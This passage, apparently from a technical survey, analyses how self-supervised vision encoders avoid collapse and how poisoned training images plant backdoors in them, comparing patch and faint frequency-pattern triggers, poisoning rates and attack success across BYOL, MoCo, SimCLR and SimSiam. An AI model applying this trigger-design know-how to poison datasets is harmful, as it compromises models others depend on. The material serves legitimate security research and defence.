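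The two-weight model also suggests why an exactly optimal predictor can perform poorly. The regression solution is p = 1/(1 + σ²), or 0.8 in the example. At that value the growth term in the equation for w vanishes, leaving only weight decay. When Tian and colleagues set a linear predictor to its regression solution, accuracy on STL-10 was at most 41%, compared with 74–75% for a linear predictor trained in the usual way. The predictor should learn quickly, but the encoder weight grows only while p is below the regression solution. This qualifies Grill and colleagues' explanation but does not refute it, because the model describes only the size of a feature, not the information in it.

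While the encoder's weight is growing, a slow target's weight is only a fraction τ of it, so the predictor moves toward τ/(1 + σ²) instead of 1/(1 + σ²). Tian and colleagues compare this to a curriculum that begins with small goals. But a slow target can also leave more features stuck near zero. In the example, setting τ = 0.9 raises the starting value needed to escape collapse from 0.2 to 0.26.

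Real outputs have many entries, but Tian and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the main directions of the predictor gradually line up with those of its inputs. Each direction then follows its own copy of the equations above. They observed this alignment when training a small ResNet on STL-10. The proof assumes a symmetric predictor. Without a slow target, a predictor forced to be symmetric reached 36.6%, while an ordinary linear predictor reached 72.9%. The analysis explains why the symmetric predictor struggles but does not resolve the ordinary case.

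The two equations also confirm, in this case, the BYOL paper's conjecture that the whole procedure is not gradient descent on any loss. If such a loss existed, the derivative of dw/dt with respect to p would equal the derivative of dp/dt with respect to w. These are w(1 − 2(1 + σ²)p) and w(2 − 2(1 + σ²)p), which differ by w, so no such loss exists. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proves this in general for smooth networks with a linear last layer, with or without the moving average. A collapsed encoder minimises the distance between the views, but training does not follow the gradient of that distance or of any other smooth function.

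### Setting the predictor without training it

Tian and colleagues turned their analysis into a method called DirectPred. It keeps a running estimate of the correlations between the predictor's inputs and splits them into principal directions, each with a strength sⱼ. It then sets the predictor's multiplier for each direction to

pⱼ = √sⱼ + ε maxᵢ sᵢ

The square root comes from the balance between w² and p² in the model. The small extra term controlled by ε moves weak directions away from zero, where they might otherwise stay. Tian and colleagues compared DirectPred with trained predictors on ImageNet.

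| Predictor | 60 passes | 300 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, trained (ordinary BYOL) | 64.7% | 72.5% |
| Linear, trained | 59.4% | 69.9% |
| Linear, set by DirectPred | 64.4% | 72.4% |

DirectPred matched the more complex trained predictor, which is good evidence that the linear analysis applies at least partly to deep networks. A further test on STL-10 also supports the analysis. When Tian and colleagues shifted the formula so that weak directions got a multiplier of zero, accuracy dropped from about 77% to about 47% and varied widely between runs. Wang and colleagues later simplified the method with DirectCopy, which rescales the correlation matrix, adds a small constant, and uses the result as the predictor. This avoids computing the principal directions at every step.

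The same equations give a first idea of how BYOL treats a rare feature. Tian and colleagues give every feature a variance of 1, which can be replaced with a variance v. Without noise from the alterations, a non-zero solution then exists only if the weight decay η is below v/4. A feature that equals 1 on the 0.5% of pictures with a coloured square and 0 on all others has an average square of 0.005. Using this as v lowers the limit on η from 0.25 to 0.00125. With η = 0.001, the square's feature needs a starting weight above 0.28 to avoid shrinking to zero, compared with 0.001 for a feature of variance 1.

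In this model, BYOL loses rare features much more easily than common ones, but this doesn't necessarily protect the shelter. If the encoder's early layers respond ten times as strongly to the square, v rises a hundredfold to 0.5, and the disadvantage of being rare almost disappears. Attackers can exploit this by choosing a conspicuous trigger.

### Running away from the teacher

Shi, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Run Away From Your Teacher*, questioned whether the online network has to approach the slow target. They replaced BYOL's loss with the sum of two distances. The first is between the online network's predictions for the two views, and the second is between the online prediction and the target's output for the same view. BYOL's loss is at most twice this sum, and minimising the sum gave results similar to BYOL's. Their method, RAFT, minimises the first distance but maximises the second,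 so the online network moves away from its earlier states.

On CIFAR-10 with a two-layer predictor, RAFT reached 71.3% accuracy, while BYOL reached 64.3% according to the paper's table and 68.1% according to its text. With a linear predictor, both methods reached about 67.6%. Shi and colleagues also prove that BYOL is a special case of RAFT under certain conditions, which would explain why moving towards the target and moving away from it can have the same effect.

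Shi and colleagues present the second term as an explicit safeguard against collapse, but their results are evidence against this. Without a predictor, RAFT gave almost identical outputs for all images and reached 11.7%, worse than BYOL without one (20.9%) and far worse than an untrained network (42.7%). The second term does not rule out collapse because an encoder can give every image the same vector and still keep moving that vector away from its earlier position. Avoiding collapse again depends on the predictor, and the paper does not explain how the predictor spreads the images out.

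One of their observations fits the model with two weights. They started a linear predictor as the identity, which passes its input through unchanged and so makes collapse easy. The loss dropped almost to zero and the images bunched together for 10 to 20 passes, then spread out again. In the model, the identity corresponds to p = 1, above the 0.8 at which growth stops. The encoder's weight therefore shrinks at first and can recover once p has fallen far enough.

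### Decorrelating features instead of contrasting images

Two methods from 2021, Barlow Twins and VICReg, prevent collapse with neither negatives nor a predictor. They compare features instead of images, as Uelwer and colleagues describe. Barlow Twins computes the correlation Cₖₗ, over a batch, between feature k in the first view and feature l in the second. Its loss is

L = Σₖ (1 − Cₖₖ)² + λ Σₖ≠ₗ Cₖₗ²

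The first sum is small when every feature agrees between the two views and varies from image to image. The second sum, weighted by λ, is small when different features carry different information. VICReg separates these aims into three terms. One pulls the embeddings of an image's two views together, another penalises any feature whose spread over the batch falls below a threshold, and the last penalises covariance between features.

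Garrido and colleagues showed in 2022 that decorrelating features and contrasting images are closely related. Put the vectors of N images in a table Z with one row per image and one column per feature. The products ZZᵀ contain the similarities between images, and the products ZᵀZ those between features. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total in both, so

(sum over pairs of images) + Σᵢ ‖rowᵢ‖⁴ = (sum over pairs of features) + Σₖ ‖columnₖ‖⁴

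where the sum over pairs adds the squared products of different rows or different columns. For example, three images with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) give 2 + 3 = 5 on the left and 0.46 + 4.54 = 5 on the right. If all rows have the same fixed length and all columns do too, the fourth powers are constant. Pushing images apart and decorrelating features then amount to the same thing.

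The condition on the columns is essential. If all three images get the vector (1, 0), the features are uncorrelated because the second one is always zero. The left side is then 6 + 3 and the right side is 0 + 9. Decorrelation alone would not prevent this collapse, so VICReg also requires a minimum spread for each feature.

BYOL has no term that spreads the outputs, but its predictor may have a similar effect. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) cites a proof by Zhang and colleagues that the predictor's gradient removes what all images have in common and decorrelates the features, much as negatives do. In the paper's own experiments, training without such a term collapsed unless a trainable predictor was added. Ponce and colleagues also cite experiments in which BYOL and SimSiam decorrelated features without an explicit penalty.

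The families are therefore more alike than their losses suggest, and BYOL may still push poisoned images apart even though it has no negatives. But how hard the methods push can differ greatly. At temperature 0.1, SimCLR's loss pushes away an image with similarity 0.7 about 400 times as hard as one with similarity 0.1, whereas for a penalty on squared similarities the ratio is only 7. No comparable figure exists for BYOL's indirect effect. If that effect resembles decorrelation, it should break up a tight cluster of triggered images less forcefully than SimCLR does.

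### What newer encoders use

In the first DINO model, from 2021, the slow teacher distributes each image over many categories learned without labels. Centring subtracts a running average so that no category dominates, and a low temperature prevents the opposite failure, equal shares for every category. DINOv2 and DINOv3 instead balance the categories over each batch. They also add a penalty when an image's vector is too close to its nearest neighbour in the batch. This explicitly pushes images apart, somewhat as SimCLR does.

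Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, predict the feature vectors of hidden parts of an input from the visible parts. I-JEPA does this for images and V-JEPA for video, and both use BYOL's combination of a predictor, a stop-gradient and a slow target. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) lists several alternatives that other JEPAs use, including variance and covariance penalties like VICReg's and a frozen teacher, which can't drift towards a constant output. LeJEPA (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces the slow teacher and the stop-gradient with a penalty called SIGReg, which compares the feature vectors along many random directions with a normal distribution that has equal spread in all of them, and penalises any difference. A collapsed encoder has no spread in any direction, so the penalty rules it out directly.

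| Method | What prevents collapse |
|---|---|
| SimCLR, MoCo | negatives |
| BYOL, I-JEPA, V-JEPA | predictor, stop-gradient and slow target |
| SimSiam | predictor and stop-gradient |
| Barlow Twins, VICReg | varied and decorrelated features |
| DINO | slow teacher, centring and low temperature |
| DINOv2, DINOv3 | slow teacher, balanced categories and repulsion from the nearest neighbour |
| LeJEPA | penalty for departing from an even normal distribution |

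Newer theory mostly refines the linear analysis. De Melo Costa and colleagues ask when a linear JEPA escapes from a nearly collapsed start. For each direction, they compute the ratio μ of a driving force to a decaying one, and the direction grows if μ is above 1. In the model with two weights and no weight decay, μ = 1/((1 + σ²) p), where p is the predictor weight. With σ² = 0.25, μ is 1.6 for p = 0.5 and 0.8 for p = 1, so only the smaller weight lets the model escape collapse. The number of directions above the threshold also limits how many independent features can emerge early. A slow target affects how fast a direction grows but not whether it does. Experiments with more than 800 configurations on tabular data confirmed the predicted boundary. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) studies feature vectors without an encoder and again finds that a stop-gradient, combined with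 a shared projection head, makes solutions without collapse possible.

What happens late in training is less clear. Ponce and colleagues proved that if training with a stop-gradient or a slow target converges, the solution is generally not collapsed. They also showed that in the linear case the solutions are generally stable. But when they ran both procedures for 300,000 steps on video with V-JEPA's code, neither seemed to converge, although classification accuracy rose for part of the training. The guarantee therefore may not apply to networks used in practice, and the evidence that these networks resist collapse is still largely experimental.

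## A visible patch as trigger: MoCo v2, BYOL and older methods compared

The loss functions alone don't show whether BYOL learns a trigger more or less easily than the contrastive methods. Saha and colleagues compared BYOL with MoCo v2 and older methods in 2021 and extended the comparison in a 2022 revision of their paper. They did not test SimCLR.

### The experiment and its averages

The experiment used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 127,000 training pictures. Saha and colleagues picked ten target classes and gave each its own trigger, a small square with a random colour pattern. For each class, they put the square on about 650 of its pictures, half of the class and 0.5% of the training data. They trained encoders on the poisoned data, then trained a linear classifier on clean pictures with correct labels. In the main comparison, the classifier was trained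 with 1% of the labels, or about 13 pictures per class.

The validation set has 50 pictures for each of 100 classes, so 4,950 pictures don't show the target class. A false positive is one of these pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class after the square is added. The attack success rate is the number of false positives divided by 4,950. Random guessing would give about 50 false positives, or 1%.

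| Method | Training task | False positives | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | predict a slow copy's output for another view | 1,442 | 29.1% |
| MSF | match the neighbours of another view | 830 | 16.8% |
| MoCo v2 | pick out the positive among negatives | 461 | 9.3% |
| Masked autoencoder | fill in hidden parts of a picture | 82 | 1.7% |
| RotNet | recognise how a picture is rotated | 63 | 1.3% |
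| Jigsaw | work out the order of shuffled pieces | 58 | 1.2% |

MSF (Mean Shift) is related to BYOL and also uses no negatives. It pulls one view of an image towards the stored vectors closest to the other view. The last three methods in the table don't match two views of an image, and the attack had little or no effect on them.

Giving the classifier 10% of the clean labels instead of 1% raised the attack success rate to 12.2% for MoCo v2, 30.1% for MSF and 37.8% for BYOL. A better classifier presumably relies more consistently on the features of the target class, which the encoder also produces for the square. The rate for Jigsaw and RotNet stayed below 1%, no higher than without poisoning. Accuracy on clean pictures changed by less than one percentage point for all five methods.

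### Large differences between targets

The averages hide a very wide spread. The table shows the attack success rate for each target class with 10% of the labels.

| Target class | MoCo v2 | BYOL | MSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 26.5% | 39.9% | 7.7% |
| Tabby cat | 27.7% | 50.8% | 3.2% |
| Ambulance | 1.5% | 8.7% | 58.7% |
| Pickup truck | 3.2% | 11.4% | 9.7% |
| Laptop | 14.8% | 71.2% | 41.7% |
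| Goose | 11.0% | 48.6% | 68.3% |
| Pirate ship | 11.9% | 23.0% | 20.1% |
| Gas mask | 5.2% | 86.3% | 25.5% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 4.4% | 13.8% | 47.8% |
| American lobster | 16.3% | 24.5% | 18.6% |

BYOL had a higher rate than MoCo v2 in all ten pairs, by a factor of 1.5 to 17. If each pair were a coin toss, BYOL would have the higher rate in all ten about once in 1,000 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the target mattered at least as much as the method, since BYOL's rates ranged from 9% to 86%.

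Which targets were easy also depended on the method. The ambulance was the hardest target for both MoCo v2 and BYOL but the second easiest for MSF. The tabby cat was the easiest for MoCo v2 and the hardest for MSF. Because each class had only one square, the experiment can't separate the effect of the class from that of the colours.

The 2021 version had five pairs, with the square on every picture of the target class and a classifier trained on all the labels. BYOL produced more false positives than MoCo v2 in every pair except the one for laptops, where MoCo v2 had 4,024 and BYOL had 2,861. Over all five pairs, BYOL averaged 3,292 and MoCo v2 averaged 2,383. The paper gives BYOL's average as 2,463, but that is the average of only three of its five results.

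### Why the square has to be in both views

Saha and colleagues changed their explanation between the two versions. In 2021, they suspected that the attack worked because cropping sometimes left the square in one view and only the dog in the other. Pulling these views together would teach the encoder to associate the square with Rottweilers.

According to the 2022 explanation, when both views in a pair contain the square, this rigid patch is easier to match than the dog. It resembles the dominant features in the feature suppression experiments.

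A control experiment supports the second explanation. When only one view of each poisoned pair contained the square, MoCo v2's false positives fell from 461 to 52, about the level of random guessing. If the first explanation were right, this setup should have been ideal for the attacker.

The contrastive loss explains this result. If only one view contains the square, encoding the square makes the two vectors less similar, so ignoring it lowers the loss. The encoder learns to ignore random colour changes for the same reason.

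The control leaves BYOL's case open, because it used MoCo v2, which has no predictor that could learn to bridge such mixed pairs.

The attacker needs the encoder not only to match the square but also to place triggered pictures near the Rottweilers. The encoder could instead put them in a cluster of their own, far from the Rottweilers. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, found that triggered pictures lie unusually close together whatever they show, even when few of them end up in the target class. They propose using this closeness as a hidden mark by which a dataset's owner can tell that someone has trained on it.

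The encoder seems to link the square to a class because the square always appears with the same kind of object. In the 2021 version, Saha and colleagues also put the square on 5% of the training pictures, chosen at random from all classes. MoCo v2's accuracy on pictures with the square was then 41.7%, against 46.6% for a clean encoder. Putting the square on a single class, only 1% of the data, lowered accuracy to 33.7%. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that a backdoor was much stronger when the poisoned pictures resembled one another than when they were chosen at random.

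### The number of poisoned pictures

For MoCo v2, the attack became much less effective as fewer pictures were poisoned. With 1% of the data poisoned, there were 1,683 false positives, an attack success rate of 34.0%. At 0.5% there were 461, and at 0.05%, or about 65 pictures, the encoder behaved almost like a clean one. The 2021 version shows a similar drop, from 2,383 false positives at 1% to 571 at 0.5%.

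Doubling the number of poisoned pictures roughly quadrupled the false positives. One likely reason is that poisoning 1% of ImageNet-100 puts the square on every picture in the target class, Rottweiler, so the encoder never trains on a clean one. At 0.5%, half of the Rottweiler pictures are clean, and MoCo v2 pushes their representations away from those of the poisoned ones.

These experiments change the number of poisoned pictures, their share of the dataset and their share of the class all at once. An attacker on the open web can't poison half of the pictures in a common class, so it matters a great deal which of the three makes the attack work.

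An experiment by Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, suggests that rare classes are at greater risk. They added 700 poisoned pictures of a single dish to ImageNet-100, trained BYOL on the result and used the encoder to classify 101 dishes. The attack success rate averaged about 63% over four target dishes. ImageNet-100 presumably contains few other pictures of these dishes, so nearly every example of the target dish that the encoder saw came from the attacker and carried the square.

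### What the comparison can show about objectives

The methods differed in many ways besides their objectives, including the quality of their features. Without poisoning and with 10% of the labels, accuracy was 72.9% for BYOL, 67.5% for MSF, 62.2% for MoCo v2, 40.1% for RotNet and 36.0% for Jigsaw. The attack success rates fall in almost the same order. A weak encoder may resist the attack simply because it has no well-defined region for Rottweilers that the square could move a picture into.

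Tejankar and colleagues provide some evidence for this by testing a poisoned BYOL encoder at several points during training. They used Rottweiler as the target class and trained the classifier on 1% of the labels.

| Passes through the data | Accuracy on clean pictures | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.2% | 73 |
| 40 | 43.6% | 392 |
| 60 | 53.1% | 3,145 |
| 100 | 60.9% | 2,690 |
| 200 | 66.4% | 1,927 |

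After 20 passes, BYOL looked about as safe as Jigsaw. With the ambulance as the target, the backdoor took even longer to appear, and false positives first exceeded 1,000 after 100 passes. The attack's failure on Jigsaw and RotNet fits the theory that it depends on matching views, but weak features would lead to the same failure.

One detail does favour the theory. Poisoning lowered RotNet's accuracy on pictures with the square from 34.6% to 26.6%, so the square evidently affected the encoder, but the additional errors were not predictions of the target class. The square's fixed colour pattern may have revealed the picture's rotation, in which case training would have encouraged the encoder to detect the square but not to associate it with Rottweilers.

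Saha and colleagues also trained MoCo v2 and BYOL with separate code, different optimisers and different batch sizes (256 images for MoCo v2 and 512 for BYOL). The published recipes train the linear classifier for 40 passes over the data for MoCo v2 and 500 for BYOL. BYOL led by almost 11 points on clean pictures, compared with about 3 points in the best 2020 results on the full ImageNet, so this MoCo v2 encoder was probably comparatively weak.

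The masked autoencoder is even harder to compare. It used a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-18, and Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on clean labelled pictures, which can partly overwrite a backdoor. Tejankar and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning on MoCo v3 with the same kind of transformer. The attack success rate was 34.5% with a linear classifier and 13.9% after fine-tuning. For a fine-tuned masked autoencoder, the rate was 2.0%, averaged over four of the ten targets. Fine-tuning therefore explains part of the autoencoder's resistance, but probably not all of it.

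The MoCo v3 result also weakens the idea that negatives protected MoCo v2. MoCo v3's loss has negatives too, but its rate was much closer to BYOL's 42.0% than to MoCo v2's 14.2% in the same study. MoCo v3 also has a predictor, a different network and far better features than MoCo v2, and any of these could explain its higher rate.

### Later replications

Tejankar and colleagues used the original study's ten pairs and training code, and two of them had worked on that study, so their results are not an independent check. Chen, Gui and colleagues (*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, 2025) and Dai and colleagues later ran the patch attack as a baseline for other work. The table compares the results for MoCo v2 and BYOL. On CIFAR-10, random guessing gives an attack success rate of 10%.

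| Study | Dataset | Share of target class poisoned | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | half | 9.3% | 29.1% |
| Tejankar and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | half | 14.2% | 42.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | half | 50.9% | 70.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | half | 67.6% | 40.1% |
| Dai and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | a tenth | about 13% | about 39% |

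BYOL was more vulnerable than MoCo v2 in all three comparisons on ImageNet-100, while the two on CIFAR-10 gave conflicting results. In the CIFAR-10 comparison where MoCo v2 was more vulnerable, BYOL had the better features (89.3% accuracy compared with 82.0%), so feature quality can't explain every difference either. Dai and colleagues also tried ImageNet-100, but the attack almost completely failed there against all four methods they tested.

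The two CIFAR-10 experiments used very different amounts of poison. Chen and colleagues give their poisoning rate as 0.5%, but their 2,500 poisoned pictures are 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Dai and colleagues poisoned 1%, all in the truck class. The original results varied so much between targets that a replication with a single target could give almost any result.

*Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* reports patch-attack results for BYOL, SimCLR and SimSiam, but not for MoCo, again with one target per dataset and 1% of the data poisoned. BYOL was the most vulnerable on ImageNet-100 (13.9%, versus 6.2% for SimCLR and 13.1% for SimSiam) and on CIFAR-100 (41.6%, versus 33.6% and 10.2%). On CIFAR-10, SimCLR was the most vulnerable at 20.8%, followed by BYOL at 17.0% and SimSiam at 12.9%.

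SimSiam is the most informative of these methods because, like BYOL, it has no negatives. If this made BYOL vulnerable, SimSiam should be similarly vulnerable, but on CIFAR-100 its rate was a quarter of BYOL's and close to SimSiam's weakest other results. In the ImageNet-100 runs by Chen and colleagues, SimSiam had almost the same rate as MoCo v2 (51.2% and 50.9%), and SimCLR had the lowest at 33.9%. BYOL's greater vulnerability on ImageNet-100 is therefore fairly well established, but its cause is probably more specific than the lack of negatives.

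Chen and colleagues also trained supervised classifiers on the same poisoned pictures, with correct labels. The attack success rate was 24.8% on ImageNet-100, lower than for any of the four self-supervised methods, and 80.9% on CIFAR-10, higher than for any of them.

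## A frequency pattern as trigger: how poisoned and clean images become entangled

The coloured square works only when both views of a picture contain it, and random cropping often cuts it out of at least one. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem with a trigger that covers the whole picture. Their attack, CTRL, adds a repeating pattern to the picture's colours, too faint for people to see. Every crop contains part of the pattern, and mirroring or recolouring the picture leaves most of it intact.

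As with the square, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of the target class and cannot otherwise influence the training. Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training pictures. That amounts to a tenth of the target class in CIFAR-10, and to the size of a whole class in ImageNet-100 and in CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

### The similarity of two poisoned views

Li and colleagues explain the attack with a simplified model. Let x be a clean picture of a Rottweiler, r the pattern and x* the picture with the pattern added. They assume that the encoder gives x* a weighted average of two vectors, each of length 1:

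f(x*) = (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for a stronger pattern. If a plus sign marks the second view, the similarity of two poisoned views is

f(x*) · f(x*⁺) = (1 − α)² f(x) · f(x⁺) + α² f(r) · f(r⁺) + α(1 − α) [ f(x) · f(r⁺) + f(r) · f(x⁺) ]

The first term is large when the two views of the dog match, and the second is large when the pattern looks the same in both views. The third, the cross term, is large when the vector of the pattern resembles the vector of the dog.

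The cross term creates the backdoor. The shelter's classifier has learned to label vectors close to f(x) as "Rottweiler". If f(r) points in the same direction as f(x), adding the pattern to an image of a poodle moves its vector towards those of the Rottweilers. If f(r) is at right angles to f(x), the pattern adds nothing to the similarity with Rottweilers.

Suppose α is 0.3 and both the dog and the pattern match perfectly across the two views. The first two terms then add to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The full sum reaches 1 only if the pattern has the same vector as the dog, so training should pull the two together. The argument applies equally to SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL, so it gives no reason to expect one of them to be more vulnerable than the others.

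### A problem with the derivation

The 0.58 is misleading because all three methods compare directions and ignore length. Both views have the same mixed vector, so their cosine similarity is already 1. The product is lower only because the average of two vectors at right angles is shorter than either one. Moving the pattern towards the dog would therefore not improve the training objective in this example.

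Some pressure remains if the views of the dog match imperfectly. With α = 0.5, a similarity of 0.8 between the two views of the dog, and a pattern that matches perfectly, raising the similarity between pattern and dog from 0 to 0.5 increases the product from 0.45 to 0.70, but the cosine only from 0.90 to 0.93. This gain approaches zero as the two views of the dog become identical.

The same problem affects a theorem in the paper. It concerns a triggered picture from another class and a clean picture of the target class, and states that their average similarity is at least

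α − ε / (2(1 − α))

where ε is the most by which the similarity of two poisoned views can fall short of 1. The proof first shows that f(r) must be close to f(x). It then uses uniformity to argue that clean pictures of different classes are at right angles on average, which leaves only the contribution of the pattern.

The first step assumes that the unscaled product of two poisoned views is close to 1. But a weighted average of two unit vectors has length close to 1 only if the vectors point in nearly the same direction or one has almost all the weight. For a pattern of moderate strength, the assumption therefore implies most of the conclusion.

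With ε = 0.1, the lower bound on similarity rises from 0.14 at α = 0.2 to 0.55 at α = 0.78, then falls below zero at α = 0.95. This fall means only that the theorem guarantees less similarity, and the similarity itself could keep rising. Li and colleagues, however, read it as a prediction that a very strong trigger weakens the link to the target class.

It is also unclear whether real encoders mix vectors this way. Li and colleagues say that the assumption holds approximately for encoders with a property called linear mixability, but they don't report testing theirs for it. A deep network could respond to the same pattern quite differently in an image of a dog than in an image of a teapot. The cross term describes well what a successful backdoor looks like in feature space, but the derivation doesn't show that the loss produces one.

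### Success rates of the pattern and the square

Li and colleagues tested the pattern on SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, and reran the attack with a coloured square for comparison. Random guessing gives an attack success rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | pattern | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | square | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
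| CIFAR-100 | pattern | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | square | 4.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | pattern | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | square | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |

The pattern beat the square in all nine comparisons, but the order of the methods changed from one dataset to the next. With the pattern, SimCLR was the most vulnerable method on CIFAR-10 and the least vulnerable on ImageNet-100. With the square, the reverse was true. Differences in feature quality can't explain much of the variation in vulnerability on CIFAR-10, because the three encoders attacked with the pattern scored within two points of one another on clean images.

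The square appeared at random positions. When Li and colleagues always put it in the same corner, its success rate fell to about chance for every method. Random crops rarely include a corner in both views, so the drop fits the earlier finding that the trigger has to be in both.

The attack's success rate varied more with the network than with the training objective. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, it was 85.3% for a ResNet-18, 79.8% for MobileNet-V2, 54.8% for SqueezeNet and 38.3% for ShuffleNet-V2, a range of 47 points. The largest gap between objectives on the same dataset was 23 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack is insensitive to the network, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

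The success rates of at least 99% in the paper's summary also depend on the attacker using a faint pattern in the training pictures and a stronger one later to set off the backdoor. Strengthening the pattern only in the test pictures raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 36% to 99%. The figures in the table also come from test pictures with a stronger pattern than the training pictures.

The attack was weaker with fewer poisoned images but still had some effect. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or 50 images, the attack's success rate against SimCLR was about 24% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on CIFAR-100.

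The pattern also lowered accuracy when the downstream task didn't include the target class. Li and colleagues trained SimCLR on poisoned CIFAR-100 pictures and used the encoder to classify CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 55.7% on clean pictures and 20.5% on triggered ones. In such cases the classifier tended to choose classes similar to the target, such as "bus" or "train" when the target was a truck.

### Later runs with the same pattern

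In their second study (2023), Li and colleagues used the pattern to compare backdoors in supervised and contrastive models, replacing SimSiam with MoCo. Three other groups have since rerun the attack, and the table shows all the results for CIFAR-10.

| Study | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% | – |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | 98.3% | 61.5% | – | 89.1% |
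| *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, 2024 | 32.2% | 23.9% | 34.8% | – |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, with blurring | 22.0% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, without blurring | 81.1% | 67.9% | 68.5% | 40.1% |
| Dai and colleagues, 2026 | 97.9% | about 66% | 93.2% | about 10% |

SimCLR was more vulnerable than BYOL in all six runs, which is the most consistent result for this trigger. BYOL's lack of negatives is probably not the reason, since SimSiam, which also uses no negatives, was at least as vulnerable as BYOL in all five runs that included it.

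The result also doesn't hold on the larger datasets. On CIFAR-100, the second study found 98.1% for SimCLR, 82.5% for BYOL and 88.8% for MoCo, but the 2024 rerun found 53.5% for SimCLR and 85.7% for BYOL. On ImageNet-100, the second study found 42.4% for SimCLR, 45.1% for BYOL and 48.1% for MoCo, which are too close to rank. The 2024 rerun found SimCLR slightly ahead of BYOL, at 46.6% and 43.2%. In the runs by Chen and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues, the attack had almost no effect on ImageNet-100 with any method.

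Blurring explains some of these differences. Chen and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with and without random blurring among the alterations. Blurring reduced the attack's success rate from 81.1% to 22.0% for SimCLR and from 67.9% to 13.4% for BYOL. It also raised accuracy on clean pictures by 2 to 3 points.

Li and colleagues used crops, mirroring and colour changes, but no blurring, so they showed only that the pattern survives these changes. The standard recipes for SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL on ImageNet all include blurring. An attacker could respond with a coarser pattern, which blurring would damage less but people would notice more easily.

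The results for MoCo are the hardest to reconcile. Dai and colleagues suggest that the attack failed on MoCo v2 because its momentum mechanism is less sensitive to the pattern. But BYOL also keeps a slowly changing copy of its encoder, and the attack reached about 66% on it in the same experiment. MoCo has such a copy too, and the attack reached 89.1% on it in the second study. The two groups may have altered their images differently, since MoCo v2 added blurring to MoCo, but neither paper tests whether this explains the difference.

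### Measuring entanglement

Li and colleagues call the mixing of poisoned pictures with clean target-class pictures in feature space "entanglement". They measure it in two ways and call both measures the entanglement ratio.

In the first study, they added the pattern to 1,000 test pictures from all classes of CIFAR-10. For each one, they found the 100 closest vectors among views of clean pictures and counted how many belonged to the target class:

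entanglement ratio = average of (neighbours from the target class / 100)

The ratio is 100% if every triggered picture, whatever it shows, is surrounded only by target-class pictures.

The second study takes 1,000 clean pictures of the target class and finds their nearest neighbours in a set with equal numbers of pictures from every class, plus as many poisoned pictures as there are pictures from each class. It then reports the share of neighbours that are poisoned. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, this share was about 31%, as high as the share of clean target-class pictures. By chance it would be about 1%.

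In supervised models, the poisoned pictures were no more common among the neighbours than pictures of an unrelated class. A supervised loss requires only that the classifier give the right label, so the classifier can label two groups of vectors "Rottweiler" even if they are far apart, one for the dogs and one for the trigger. A backdoor in an encoder can't work this way, because the shelter trains its classifier only on clean pictures.

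The second measure has a weakness because the paper doesn't make clear what the poisoned pictures show. If they are target-class pictures with a faint pattern, like those in the training data, they could be close to clean target-class pictures even if the encoder had no backdoor. The first measure is more convincing because it uses triggered pictures from all classes.

*Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* disputes the finding. It tracked the cosine similarity between the centres of the triggered pictures and the target class while SimCLR trained on CIFAR-10. This similarity did not become high relative to the similarities between ordinary classes with either the pattern or the square. But the pattern's success rate in that paper was only 32.2%, so the measurement may describe an attack that mostly failed. It doesn't rule out strong entanglement in runs where the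 attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Even then, the triggered pictures in the second study formed a much denser cluster than any clean class, rather than spreading out among the Rottweilers as ordinary Rottweiler pictures would. A tight cluster inside or beside the region of the target class would fit both findings. *DIFT*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, uses such clusters to find poisoned pictures early in training.

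Li and colleagues also cut off a backdoored SimCLR encoder at different depths and trained a classifier on the output at each depth. After an early block, accuracy was 64.5% and the attack success rate was 15.2%. These rose to 72.1% and 54.2% further into the network, and to 83.1% and 86.4% at the end. The link between the pattern and the target class evidently builds up along with the features that distinguish the classes, so removing a few layers to get rid of the backdoor would also remove some of those features.

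### Triggers that are too strong

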